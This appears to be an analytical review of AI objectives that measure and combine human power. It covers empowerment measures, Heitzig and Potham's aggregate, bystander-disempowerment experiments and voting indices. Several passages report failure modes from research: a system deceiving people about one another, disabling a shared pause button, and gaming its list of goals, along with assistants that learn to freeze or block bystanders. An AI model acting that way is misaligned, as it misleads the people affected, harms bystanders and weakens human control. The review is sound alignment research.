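- If he would choose at random, she has about 0.56 bits, because he sometimes picks the first station even when his radio is free.
- If he always listens to the first station, she has 0 bits.

The last case is worrying because someone who has learned to want only what a more powerful person allows would appear to be under nobody's influence.

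Neither version distinguishes helping from harming. Suppose Ruth has no switch, but Omar trusts her taste in music and plays whatever station she recommends. She can recommend any of four stations, so she has 2 bits of transfer empowerment over what he plays, more than the switch gave her. Yet he can still play whatever he likes. If we subtracted transfer empowerment from the total, we would penalise Ruth more for giving recommendations Omar trusts than for having a switch that can limit his choices.

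Researchers have used the measure for both purposes. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of simulated agents in which a speaker knows which landmark is the target and a listener has to go there. In one version the speaker has only five symbols for six landmarks, so it can't give each landmark its own symbol and probably does better by giving directions. The agents performed better when they were rewarded for transfer empowerment as well as success. The extra reward teaches them to react to each other, and they learn which reactions are useful from the reward for success.

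By contrast, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, designed an enemy for a computer game. It looks three moves ahead and chooses the action with the highest score:

0.5 × (its own empowerment) − 0.5 × (the player's empowerment) + 0.1 × (its transfer empowerment over the player)

The last term keeps the enemy close enough to affect the player later, even when the enemy can't do any damage yet. Influence over another agent supports cooperation in the robot and speaker examples, but makes cruelty easier in the enemy example.

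### Penalties for power over teammates

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power only by the harm it can do. They define a teammate's power over you as the reward you can expect if everyone behaves as usual, minus the reward you would get if the teammate did the worst possible thing to you for one step. They then train each agent to maximise its reward minus λ times this power, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

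In the simplest example, each player can choose a risky action, which yields 3 unless the other player reduces that to 0, or a safe action, which always yields 2. The risky action scores 3 − 3λ, so a player prefers the safe one if λ is more than ⅓.

They also tested the penalty in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks make soup, one with onions and the other with tomatoes. They share a pot, and each has a private pot further away. If one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, they can make nine soups in the time allowed. If both use private pots, they can make only eight, but neither can spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. The agents scored 104.9 on average without the penalty and 94.4 with it. The penalty reduced the power over one agent from 217 to 86 and over the other from 204 to 77. In another version, mixing the wrong ingredients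 caused an explosion that took 100,000 points off the score. The penalty again lowered the score by about a tenth, and it reduced the average power over each agent from more than 100,000 to less than 140.

The penalty is another assumption about other people. Subtracting λ times the difference between the expected and worst results is the same as weighting the expected result by 1 − λ and the worst by λ, so agents trust their teammates completely when λ is 0 and assume the worst when it is 1. Li and Dennis prove a version of this result for longer games, where training with the penalty is equivalent to preparing for a small chance that a teammate turns hostile for one step.

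Li and Dennis apply the penalty at every stage of the game. If they applied it only at the start, an agent whose teammate had just misbehaved would no longer have any reason to be careful and would trust the teammate more than before.

Their measure also applies to the radios, with bits in place of reward. If Omar never uses his switch, he could cut Ruth's choice of stations from 2 bits to 0, so his power over her is 2 bits. If he always uses it, he can't reduce her choice any further, so his power over her is 0. The damage then appears in Ruth's own score. The measure is useful as part of an objective that includes that score, but on its own it would make a constant oppressor look harmless.

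### Parents, teachers, employers and judges

Some power over other people is useful or even necessary. In *Freedom and Equality Freedom from Domination Part 1* (2019), emptywheel points out that to protect women, children and workers, the state must interfere with husbands and fathers, school boards and employers, who would say that this restricts their own freedom. Counting all power means accepting their complaint at face value, while ignoring their power over others means dismissing it, even when some of that power benefits the people under it.

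Parents are a hard case because small children can't consent to much or control their parents. Suppose a child has four things to play with, and one of them could injure her so badly that she would have no choices tomorrow. A parent who locks it away reduces her power today from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and protects 2 bits tomorrow. A parent who locks away two of the others as well leaves her with 0 bits today and protects the same 2 bits. Measuring the child's power over time distinguishes the two parents without giving either credit for power over her. That measure wouldn't show whether she has any protection from a parent who goes too far, which is what Pettit would ask.

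A good teacher has high transfer empowerment, because pupils do what the teacher suggests. Most of the value of this power lies in what the pupils can later do without the teacher. If we count the teacher's influence in addition to the pupils' abilities, we credit the same achievement twice, and if we subtract it, we discourage teaching.

Employers usually have their workers' consent. An interview with Pettit in *Persuasion* discusses David Brent, the boss in the British sitcom *The Office*, whose employees may have more liberties than they should but still chafe at depending on his whims. If they could easily find other jobs, being able to quit would work like the release button on the radio. If they couldn't, their consent would be more like Ruth's contract for life. The same employment contract can therefore be acceptable or dominating, depending on what other jobs are available.

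Judges' power over other people gives implausible totals whether we add it or subtract it. A judge who decides a thousand cases, each with two possible verdicts, has 1,000 bits of power if we count every verdict the judge could reach. That is as much as 500 people have when each chooses among four radio stations. Appointing a judge does not seem to make a society that much more powerful. But if we subtract those 1,000 bits, a society without courts looks much better than one with them.

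An electrician can remove the switches from the radios, but most disputes have no such fix, because people interfere with one another using their hands, their money or their knowledge. Somebody has to stop them, and that person needs power over them. Suppose Lena can disable either switch, and does so whenever anyone tries to use it. Ruth and Omar then have 2 bits each. If we subtract Lena's power over each of them, 1 bit per person, the total is only 2 bits, the same as if she weren't there and nobody ever used a switch. If we ignore her power, the total is 4 bits, but it would still be 4 if she could also lock the radios herself and we assumed that she never would. Only the rule based on non-domination distinguishes a Lena who can lock the radios from one who can't, and to apply it we need to know who can stop her.

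## How do AI objectives combine the power of people who affect one another?

Most research on AI systems that increase human power deals with one person at a time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list a few exceptions, which combine either people's empowerment, without reference to goals, or their preferences, without measuring power. Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should work out each person's goal-attainment power I and combine the results into one total:

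P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

The designer chooses the positive number ξ (xi). The higher it is, the more the total depends on the people with the least power. When ξ is 1, each person adds to the sum one divided by 2^I, the effective number of goals they can attain. Someone with four attainable goals adds ¼, and someone with only one adds 1. The sum measures how powerless people are, and the minus sign and logarithm turn it into bits of power.

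Here is P, with ξ = 1, for three ways of dividing 4 bits between Ruth and Omar:

| Ruth (bits) | Omar (bits) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.09 |

A plain sum gave the same total whether Omar controlled both radios or each person controlled one, but P is more than a bit higher when each controls one.

### Three axioms about groups

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose this way of combining people because it had properties they wanted. In August 2026 they derived it from axioms, three of which matter most when people affect one another:

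- P depends only on people's individual powers.
- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the first doesn't end up weaker than the second.
- If there is only one person, her P in two independent situations is the sum of her P in each.

With some more technical axioms, they prove, these leave only the formula above, with ξ still to be chosen.

The third axiom can't extend to several people, because a measure that penalises inequality can't be additive for a group. Suppose Ruth has 2 bits of power at home and none at work, while Omar has none at home and 2 at work. Each has 2 bits overall, as they would if both had 1 bit in each place, so P must be the same for both arrangements. But the second axiom makes P lower in each place when one person has all the power there. If P were additive, its total would therefore be lower for the first arrangement, not the same.

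This also means that P doesn't estimate joint power, even where a plain sum would be correct. When Ruth had a dimmer with eight settings and Omar had a switch in another room, their joint power was 4 bits, the sum of 3 and 1, but P is 0.68.

The choice of ξ determines how well P protects people with little power. Heitzig and Potham prove that if someone loses her last bit, no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can make up for it, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, one other person's gain cannot outweigh her loss, but two people's gains can if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. A million people's gains can outweigh it if each gains about 0.0000015 bits. Preventing that would require a ξ of about 20, and P would then reflect little except the power of the weakest.

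Smaller trades work similarly. With ξ = 1, if Ruth has 20 options and loses one, the system could make up for it by giving two more options to someone else who has 20, or five more to someone who has 40.

P also depends on how many people there are. Four people with 2 bits each have a P of 0, and eight have a P of −1. Each person adds to the sum of powerlessness, so adding someone lowers P unless that person is infinitely powerful. The formula assumes a fixed list of people. If one of the four dies and stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls from 0 to −0.81. If the designer removes her from the list, P rises to 0.42, and the system would have an incentive to bring about deaths. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human could cause problems in large settings.

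### From a total to an action

P describes a single moment. To choose an action, the system predicts P at each later moment, combines the predictions with less weight on the distant future, and penalises both uncertainty and uneven power over time. It then picks an action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. At one setting, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be picked. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it fully might drive those aspects to terrible levels.

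They also suggest a more modest use, in which the system helps its user with ordinary tasks but may not take an action that would reduce total human power in the long run.

A drawback of combining people first and moments second is that the system has no reason to prefer that people take turns having more power. Suppose Ruth has 3 bits and Omar 1 every year, or they swap places each year. P is 0.68 every year in both cases. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the opposite order, which first combines each person's power over a lifetime and can favour taking turns. The paper combines people first for mostly practical reasons, such as being able to compare the power of different generations.

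### Ten people and one exit again

Penalising inequality is different from detecting double counting. Cohen's locked room illustrates the difference because all ten people in it have equal power. The table gives P with ξ = 1 for rooms in which each exit works once.

| Exits | P, others stay | P, others try half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.32 | −3.27 |
| 2 | −2.32 | −3.11 |
| 5 | −2.32 | −2.50 |
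| 10 | −2.32 | −2.32 |

When everyone has the same power, P is that power minus the logarithm of the number of people. Here it is the average power minus 3.32, so any double counting in the average raises P by the same amount. If the system assumes that the others will stay put, it has no reason to unlock a second door. Raising ξ doesn't help, because there is no inequality to penalise.

The model of how people behave is what distinguishes the rooms. Heitzig and Potham's averaging over other people's goals gives the last column if each of the ten is as likely to want to leave as to stay. The accuracy of the result depends on that assumption. If the system instead expects each of the others to try the door one time in a hundred, P for the single exit is −2.39, and the total barely reflects the shortage of exits.

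Their framework seems to prevent the system from raising P by discouraging people from trying. Suppose half the people want to leave, but only one in fifty of those will try. People then rarely block one another, but the same model predicts that each person who wants to leave will hardly ever try, so her chance of getting out is about 2%. P falls to −3.32, slightly below its value when everyone who wanted to leave tried the door.

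### Equal shares, with exceptions

Heitzig and Potham expect the system to divide resources equally in most cases. In 2025 they proved this for two people when each person's power depends only on their own share and each extra unit adds no more power than the one before. For example, if every unit of money buys 1 bit of power, splitting 4 units equally gives a P of 1, and splitting them three to one gives 0.68.

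The result can fail when larger shares are disproportionately useful. Suppose power in bits is the square of the share, so that a half share gives 0.25 bits and a whole share gives 1 bit. With ξ = 1, P is then higher if one person gets everything (−0.58) than if the two split equally (−0.75). The 2026 paper allows for such exceptions and lists equal division among the behaviours it predicts without formal analysis.

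People who obstruct each other can easily end up in this exceptional case. At the doorway, Ruth and Omar have 0.32 bits each if both step forward half the time, so P is −0.68. If the system reserves the door for Ruth, she has 1 bit and Omar has 0, which raises P to −0.58. An objective designed to resist inequality would therefore give Ruth the door permanently, unless ξ were above about 2.25. But if both can wait a moment for what they want, taking turns gives each of them nearly 1 bit and brings P close to 0.

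The 2025 paper also has a more detailed model of money, in which the world has many independent features. An agent controls each one and tosses a coin to set it unless somebody pays for a particular choice. The best division of money is again equal. But the model calculates what each person's money can buy as if nobody else were buying. If Ruth and Omar paid the same agent for opposite choices, the model would count both purchases, even though at least one of them would not get what they paid for.

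### The means of harming others

Heitzig and Potham predict, without proof, that the system would rarely give people the means to harm others. Their 2025 calculation concerns a person who might harm herself. She can attain 100 goals, and the system could give her a pill that causes a permanent coma. The option adds a little to her power, but a system that gives weight to the future would provide the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step were below about one in a million.

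Harm to others is less clear-cut. With a plain sum, the system would give Ruth the switch that locks Omar's radio if she used it less than 42% of the time. With P, that limit falls to 25% when ξ is 1 and to about 2% when ξ is 20. These lower limits support the prediction so far.

Now suppose Ruth has no radio, and so no power. The switch would give her a first bit, which P weights heavily. With ξ = 1, P rises even if she locks Omar's radio almost two-thirds of the time. Penalising inequality makes the system less likely to arm the strong but can make it more likely to arm the weak, so it doesn't make the system less likely to supply the means of harm in general. Some people may want the system to arm the weak, for instance where the weak need to defend themselves.

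### False expectations

The third prediction is that the system might mislead people about one another. The evidence is a worked example, the dilemma in which two people cooperate because the system has convinced each that the other will defect. With ξ = 1, the deception raises P from −3.32 to −1.83. A plain sum rises by almost the same amount, so penalising inequality does little to change the incentive. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that such deception could occur wherever people who understand one another correctly tend to settle on outcomes that are bad for their total power.

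They aren't sure that this is a fault, since the system would deceive people only when doing so raised total human power. That defence assumes that P measures total human power well enough to settle the matter. A system that overestimated how much people get in one another's way would also overestimate the benefit of lying to them. P itself doesn't penalise deception, so the penalty they suggest for false beliefs would be an addition to it.

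### Proofs about one person

The 2026 paper has four propositions about how the system would behave, and each involves one person. The system would limit the number of options it offers to avoid overwhelming her. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. For example, if she gives the wrong order one time in ten and doesn't mind waiting, it would check once before obeying. It would make binding commitments. It would usually disable a button that destroys it but leave a pause button working, unless she was too likely to press the button or relied too heavily on the system's help.

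The last result may not hold for a large group. Suppose a hundred people each have a pause button and each presses it 1% of the time. At any moment, there is a 63% chance that somebody has paused the system for everyone. A person's button makes a difference only when nobody else has pressed theirs, which is true 37% of the time. As the group grows, each button therefore helps its owner less and hinders the others more. A system guided by P would probably be more likely to disable a shared pause button than a private one.

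P also leaves out the AI system's own power, which can grow as a side effect of helping. In an example from 2025, the system helps a person by opening a series of boxes full of switches. Some switches have labels she can read, but more than half have labels that only the system can read. The system gives her the switches she can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. Her power rises with each box, but the system's rises faster. If the system could use its switches against her, the measure of her power should reflect that, but only if the system correctly predicts its own later behavior.

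### Tests so far

The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human. A locked door stood between the human and part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without anyone telling the robot what the human wants. It can't show how the objective handles people who affect one another, because there is only one person. P is therefore just ξ times her power, with no one else's power to compare it to, and only the robot can get in her way.

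*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is the closest test with two people. It places a bystander beside the user, but instead of increasing P, its assistant increases the user's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large settings with real people, and for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, published a follow-up in November 2026 that still covers one human and one robot. They present their results as the base case for an extension to several people. They do not claim that goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself, and they warn that a system told to increase it could game the list of goals.

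Such gaming would matter more in a group, because the goals determine who counts as needing help under P. Suppose Ruth and Omar can each choose among four stations and control the volume, but only Omar's list of goals distinguishes between loud and soft. He then appears to have 3 bits to her 2. With ξ = 1, another bit would reduce the sum of powerlessness by ⅛ if it went to Ruth, but by only 1/16 if it went to Omar. The system would therefore help Ruth first, although the two can do exactly the same things. Double counting has a similar effect. If the system credits people in a crowded place with options that they can't all use, they appear more powerful than they are, and the system will help somebody else instead.

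## What happens to bystanders when an assistant empowers one user?

Heitzig and Potham's total covers everyone it lists, but most assistants work for one person while others are nearby. A hospital robot that helps a nurse, for example, shares the corridors with patients and other staff. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to bystanders when an assistant tries to increase only its user's empowerment. They later revised the study, with Zhang as a fourth author, under the title *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

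An objective that doesn't require guessing the user's goals is especially suited to caregiving. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner noted in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025) that the aim in caregiving may be to improve someone's autonomy in general rather than to help with a single task.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

*Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant minus the bystander's empowerment with the trained one. Yang and colleagues use a reference assistant that acts at random. They add up empowerment over time, giving later moments less weight, and average the result over starting positions.

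The program estimates empowerment by simulation. For each action a person could take first, it lets everyone move at random for a few steps and records where that person ends up. The estimate assumes that other people act at random, and it omits the search for the best way to choose the first action, which the original definition of empowerment requires.

Suppose Ruth is the user and Omar the bystander. Each can step in four directions or stand still, and we look one step ahead. Ruth starts in a corner with boxes on both open sides, so all five actions leave her where she is and she has 0 bits. Omar is in a hallway with a free square on either side. Two of his actions move him and three don't, which gives him 1.37 bits. The assistant can open one of Ruth's exits by pushing a box away, either into a square next to Omar or somewhere harmless.

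| | Ruth (bits) | Omar (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Box pushed into the hallway | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Box pushed somewhere harmless | 0.72 | 1.37 | 2.09 |

If the assistant cares only about Ruth's empowerment, it has no reason to prefer one push to the other. Compared with doing nothing, the push into the hallway reduces Omar's empowerment by 0.65 bits, while the other push doesn't reduce it.

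The revised version of the study includes a theorem about actions like the push into the hallway, which help the user by at least one set amount and harm the bystander by at least another. The assistant's excess of harmful trades measures how much more likely the trained assistant is than the reference assistant to take such actions, added up over the states the trained assistant reaches, again with less weight on later ones. The bystander's loss grows with this excess and with the minimum loss per trade, unless the assistant's other actions make up for it. If Omar loses at least 0.65 bits in each trade and the trained assistant makes the equivalent of two more trades than the reference assistant, he is at least 1.3 bits worse off before any compensation.

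This accounting traces a bystander's loss to particular actions, but we still need experiments to find out how often such actions are available and whether an assistant learns to take them.

### Four assistants and 100 layouts each

The experiments use 5 × 5 grids containing walls, boxes, a user and a bystander. Each person gets a reward for reaching their own goal, and one person's reward doesn't reduce the other's. People can't walk through each other, and only the assistant can move boxes.

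Yang and colleagues tested assistants with four levels of capability. The first is a robot in the grid that can push an adjacent box, and the second can also pull boxes. The third has no body and can move any box. The fourth can also freeze the bystander in place, for four steps at a time in the first version of the study. For each level, they generated 100 random layouts and trained assistants by trial and error for 1.25 million steps. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment. Others inferred the user's goal and tried to make the user more likely to reach it.

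The table shows how often the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes (three levels) | 43, 56 and 31% | 49, 61 and 58% |
| Move boxes and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 100 layouts per level, gaps of five or six points, as in the first two pairs, could easily be chance, but the gaps in the other two pairs are too large for that. The first version of the study presented disempowerment as a danger of objectives that ignore people's goals. These figures suggest that knowing the user's goal doesn't help the bystander, whom both objectives leave out, and can make things much worse.

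The difference between 27% and 96% comes mostly from how the two assistants model the bystander. Suppose Omar is about to step into a gap that Ruth needs. An assistant that expects this can predict that freezing him will keep the gap open. The assistant that maximises empowerment scores Ruth's position as if Omar picked one of his five actions at random, so it expects the gap to stay open four times in five without freezing him and has much less to gain from doing so. Omar is safer with this assistant because it misjudges how much he gets in Ruth's way, so no one should rely on this as a protection.

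In a grid that Yang and colleagues designed by hand for the first version, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and used the freeze more often as training went on.

### Blocked hallways

The hand-designed grids show how bystanders lose power without anyone intending it. In one of them, the assistant pushes a box to the right to make room for the user, and the box blocks the hallway that the bystander needs. The assistant could pull the box back, but never does. It could also have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box.

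An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, but it harmed the bystander about as much. Weakening an assistant therefore does not reliably protect other people. In other layouts, the assistants created new bottlenecks with boxes or left someone trapped.

The first version also tested three simpler substitutes for empowerment: how widely the user's final positions vary, how many squares the user can reach, and how unpredictable the user's final position is. With each one, the assistant disempowered the bystander in all four hand-designed grids. The bystander's reward fell along with their empowerment, so the harm wasn't just a result of how empowerment was measured.

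### How far the rates carry over

The percentages describe layouts built to make the problem possible. The program that generates the random layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes beside it. It then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The user begins with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose, so the 43% figure doesn't estimate the chance that a household robot will get in somebody's way. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment needs some kind of bottleneck, and a 5 × 5 grid has little room to go around one, but they don't think the user has to start out trapped.

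The simulated people follow fixed rules. In the revised version, a route planner moves each of them towards their goal, so they can change course when a box is in the way. But they never learn to avoid the assistant, ask it to move a box or complain to the user. Real bystanders would do all of these things, which might reduce the harm. They might also give up on a hallway that the assistant keeps blocking, which would make the harm harder to see.

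Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on the reference assistant it is compared with. A random assistant pushes boxes around and will free some trapped people by accident, so an assistant that ignores a trapped bystander disempowers them relative to it, but not relative to an assistant that does nothing. Freezing can have the opposite effect. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. This may account for part of the drop to 27%, and an idle reference might have given a higher figure.

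### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 variations of the hallway grid, moving the goal and a key that people had to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

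In those 106 layouts, the assistant with the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. An appendix to the first version reverses the split, with 51 layouts improved and 55 not. The changes were small. Where the bystander gained, their empowerment was about 2% higher than with a random assistant, and elsewhere it was about 0.6% lower.

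Across the 106 layouts, this significantly lowered the user's reward and significantly raised the bystander's, compared with an assistant devoted to the user alone. In the original hallway grid, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

Yang and colleagues call the combined objective "joint empowerment" and trace it to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. In that paper, however, the term means a measure of joint power, the most information that everyone's actions together can carry into the next state. The combined objective is the sum of individual powers. Each person's influence is estimated with everyone else moving at random, so the sum may leave out some of that influence, but it doesn't count any of it twice.

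Double counting therefore can't explain the user's loss. Some of the loss may not come from a real conflict between the two people either. In the original hallway grid, the assistant could have stepped aside, which would have helped the user as much as pushing the box, without harming the bystander. An assistant that perfectly maximised the sum should have found an option at least as good as that. Yet the user's empowerment and reward fell in that grid too, probably because of a problem in the training or the estimates.

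When the user can gain power only at a bystander's expense, the sum of their powers includes the bystander's loss but gives no reason to weigh it more or less heavily. In the example with Ruth and Omar, the sum is highest if the box goes somewhere harmless. If it can only go in the hallway, pushing it there still raises the sum, because Ruth gains 0.72 bits and Omar loses 0.65. If Omar's bits counted for more than about 1.11 times as much as Ruth's, the assistant would leave her boxed in. An inequality-averse total like the one Heitzig and Potham propose would be higher after the push, since the push leaves the two equally powerful.

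The right weights seem to depend on facts the grid leaves out. Someone who pays for a robot to help her at home may reasonably expect it to put her first, while patients in a hospital corridor never agreed to make way for the nurse's robot. One could also forbid the assistant to leave a bystander with less power than the reference assistant would. That would protect Omar completely, but Ruth would stay in her corner whenever freeing her reduced his power even slightly.

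The two versions of the study judge the result differently. The first says that an assistant which gives up so much of its user's reward may not be effective at its main job. The revised version suggests that such an assistant could be better aligned with the values of society as a whole, but leaves the question open. The first version also notes that having several bystanders poses a practical difficulty, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

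### Bystanders in 2026

In a later experiment, Shah and colleagues simulated a flock in which empowering a leader left the helpers themselves worse off. Another, by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, compared empowerment, goal-attainment power and how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal, using randomly generated situations with one person. The three measures were somewhat correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. An assistant that protected a bystander's empowerment could therefore still make the bystander's goals harder to reach.

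Research on assistants in real-world use has mostly looked at the users. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and finds a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. It defines disempowerment as a user risking a distorted picture of reality, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions against their own values. The definition doesn't cover people whom the user talks about, or acts against with the assistant's help.

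Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants that were built for one user but came to involve other people. An assistant may reveal one person's stored data to someone else who uses the assistant, infer sensitive facts about people who have never used it, or mistake a visitor's words for instructions from its owner. We can't infer from the review how common these harms are, because it included only studies that described such a risk.

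Few of these harms physically block a bystander, as a box in a hallway would. If an assistant works out from Ruth's messages that Omar is ill and tells her, Omar can still go wherever he could before, so an estimate of empowerment based on where he can end up would record no loss. A measure of goal-attainment power could record one, but only if somebody had listed "Ruth doesn't know that Omar is ill" among his goals.

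## How do measures of total power score vetoes and checks and balances?

A rule that an assistant may never leave a bystander with less power would work like a veto for the bystander. Constitutions deliberately create vetoes by requiring several people or bodies to agree before anything changes. Vetoes reduce what the group can do but increase what each member can prevent, so any single total depends on how these two effects are weighted.

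### Coleman's three measures

The sociologist James Coleman measured the two effects separately in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which he published in its final form in 1971. The economist Dennis Leech gives the formulas in *The use of Coleman's power indices* (2002). If every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, then:

- a body's *power to act* is the share of combinations in which the proposal passes;
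- a member's *power to prevent action* is the share of passing combinations that she could defeat by switching to no;
- a member's *power to initiate action* is the share of failing combinations that she could rescue by switching to yes.

Three members, Ruth, Omar and Lena, can vote yes or no in eight combinations. Under unanimity, a proposal passes in only one of them. Any member could defeat it by voting no, so each has complete power to prevent action. Of the seven combinations that fail, Ruth could make the proposal pass by switching her vote in only the one where Omar and Lena have both voted yes.

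| Rule for three voters | To act | To prevent | To initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Unanimity | 1/8 | 1 each | 1/7 each |
| Ruth and at least one other | 3/8 | 1 for Ruth, 1/3 for the others | 3/5 for Ruth, 1/5 for the others |
| Ruth decides alone | 1/2 | 1 for Ruth, 0 for the others | 1 for Ruth, 0 for the others |
| Any one vote is enough | 7/8 | 1/7 each | 1 each |

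Under the last rule, any one person can trigger the action, as with a fire alarm. Coleman also applied this rule to farmers beside a stream, any one of whom can pollute it. Their power to act is very high, which is bad for anyone who drinks the water.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of a member's powers to prevent and to initiate action, an average that stays close to the smaller number. The total of pivotal power is therefore low under unanimity, even though everyone has a veto. Leech shows that the measure also equals twice the power to prevent action times the body's power to act, which is 2 × 1 × 1/8 = 1/4 under unanimity. Leech objects to treating Coleman's measures as equivalent to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, because they are equal only when the body's power to act is 1/2.

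Adding a second chamber has a milder effect than giving every member a veto. If two three-member chambers must each approve a proposal by majority, the power to act falls to 1/4. Each member can still prevent action half the time, but her power to initiate it drops from 1/2 to 1/6.

### The same committees in bits

We score these committees with Heitzig and Potham's measures, assuming that the only possible goals are passing the proposal and defeating it, that the others vote by coin toss, and that delay carries no penalty. Under majority rule, Ruth gets the result she wants three times in four, so her power is log₂(9/16 + 9/16) = 0.17 bits. Under unanimity, she can always block a proposal, but one she supports passes only one time in four, so her power is log₂(1 + 1/16) = 0.09 bits. P is the group's total power with ξ = 1.

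| Rule for three voters | Individual power (bits) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.17 each | 0.51 | −1.42 |
| Unanimity | 0.09 each | 0.26 | −1.50 |
| Ruth and at least one other | 0.64 for Ruth, −0.30 for the others | 0.04 | −1.63 |
| Ruth decides alone | 1 for Ruth, −1 for the others | −1 | −2.17 |
| Any one vote is enough | 0.09 each | 0.26 | −1.50 |

Majority rule scores slightly better than unanimity, and both score much better than dictatorship. A veto for Ruth alone scores worse than a veto for everyone, because it makes the other two less powerful. Unanimity and the fire-alarm rule score the same, since neither measure treats the status quo as special.

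Majority rule loses its small lead in larger committees. With five members, each has −0.08 bits under majority rule and 0.006 bits under unanimity, and P is −2.40 and −2.32 respectively. As a committee grows, a majority vote becomes more like a coin toss from each member's point of view (−1 bit), and a unanimous vote becomes more like a lamp that is stuck off (0 bits). So vetoes give larger committees a higher total, but only because predictable results score higher than unpredictable ones, whether or not the vetoes protect anybody.

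This reversal depends on the exponent of 2 in the formula for individual power. With an exponent of 1.5, majority rule in the committee of five again scores higher, at 0.19 bits for each member compared with 0.02. The symmetry argument for an exponent of 2 seems a weak basis for deciding how a committee should vote.

### What a veto guarantees

The figures change if we assume that the other members do their worst. Under majority rule, Omar and Lena can outvote Ruth whichever result she wants, so she can guarantee nothing and her power is minus infinity. Under unanimity, she can guarantee that the proposal fails, which gives her 0 bits. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models agenda control, the power to keep options off the table, as a decline in what a person can guarantee. By that standard, a veto protects Ruth's position even before anyone makes a proposal.

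The value of the guarantee depends on the status quo. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena each have a radio that gets four stations, and each votes for whatever gives their own radio more. Somebody proposes to lock Lena's radio on one station and give the other two eight stations each. Ruth and Omar pass this under majority rule, but under unanimity Lena vetoes it.

Now suppose Ruth starts with sixteen stations and the others with two each, and a proposal would give everyone four. Omar and Lena pass it under majority rule, but Ruth vetoes it under unanimity. The table shows P after the vote.

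| Stations at the start | Proposal | P under majority rule | P under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four each | Eight for Ruth, eight for Omar, one for Lena | −0.32 | 0.42 |
| Sixteen for Ruth, two each for the others | Four each | 0.42 | −0.09 |

Unanimity protects Lena in the first case and Ruth's privilege in the second. If a committee faced a mixture of these two cases, unanimity would give a higher average P when more than about 40% of them were like the first. A plain sum would not help compare the rules, because it is 6 bits before and after both proposals.

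### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around this dependence on the status quo, most fully in his book *Veto Players* (2002). A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The changes that every veto player would accept form the *winset* of the status quo. Policy is stable when the winset is small and cannot change when it is empty.

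Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena share an office at 18 degrees, and each has a veto over the thermostat. Ruth wants 20 degrees, Omar 21 and Lena 24. Each accepts any temperature closer to their ideal than 18 is, so Ruth accepts anything up to 22, Omar up to 24 and Lena up to 30. All three therefore accept anything between 18 and 22, as if only Ruth had a veto. Omar's veto makes no difference wherever the thermostat starts, because his ideal lies between the other two. But if Sam, who wants 17 degrees, also gets a veto, the thermostat stays at 18.

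By contrast, if people vote by coin toss, every extra veto halves the power to act. Coleman's figure is the same for Omar's harmless veto as for Sam's, which stops everything. Tsebelis's theory separates the two, but only because it uses people's preferences, which a game form leaves out. Tsebelis also doesn't treat stability as good in itself. People will want many veto players if they like the current policy and few if they don't.

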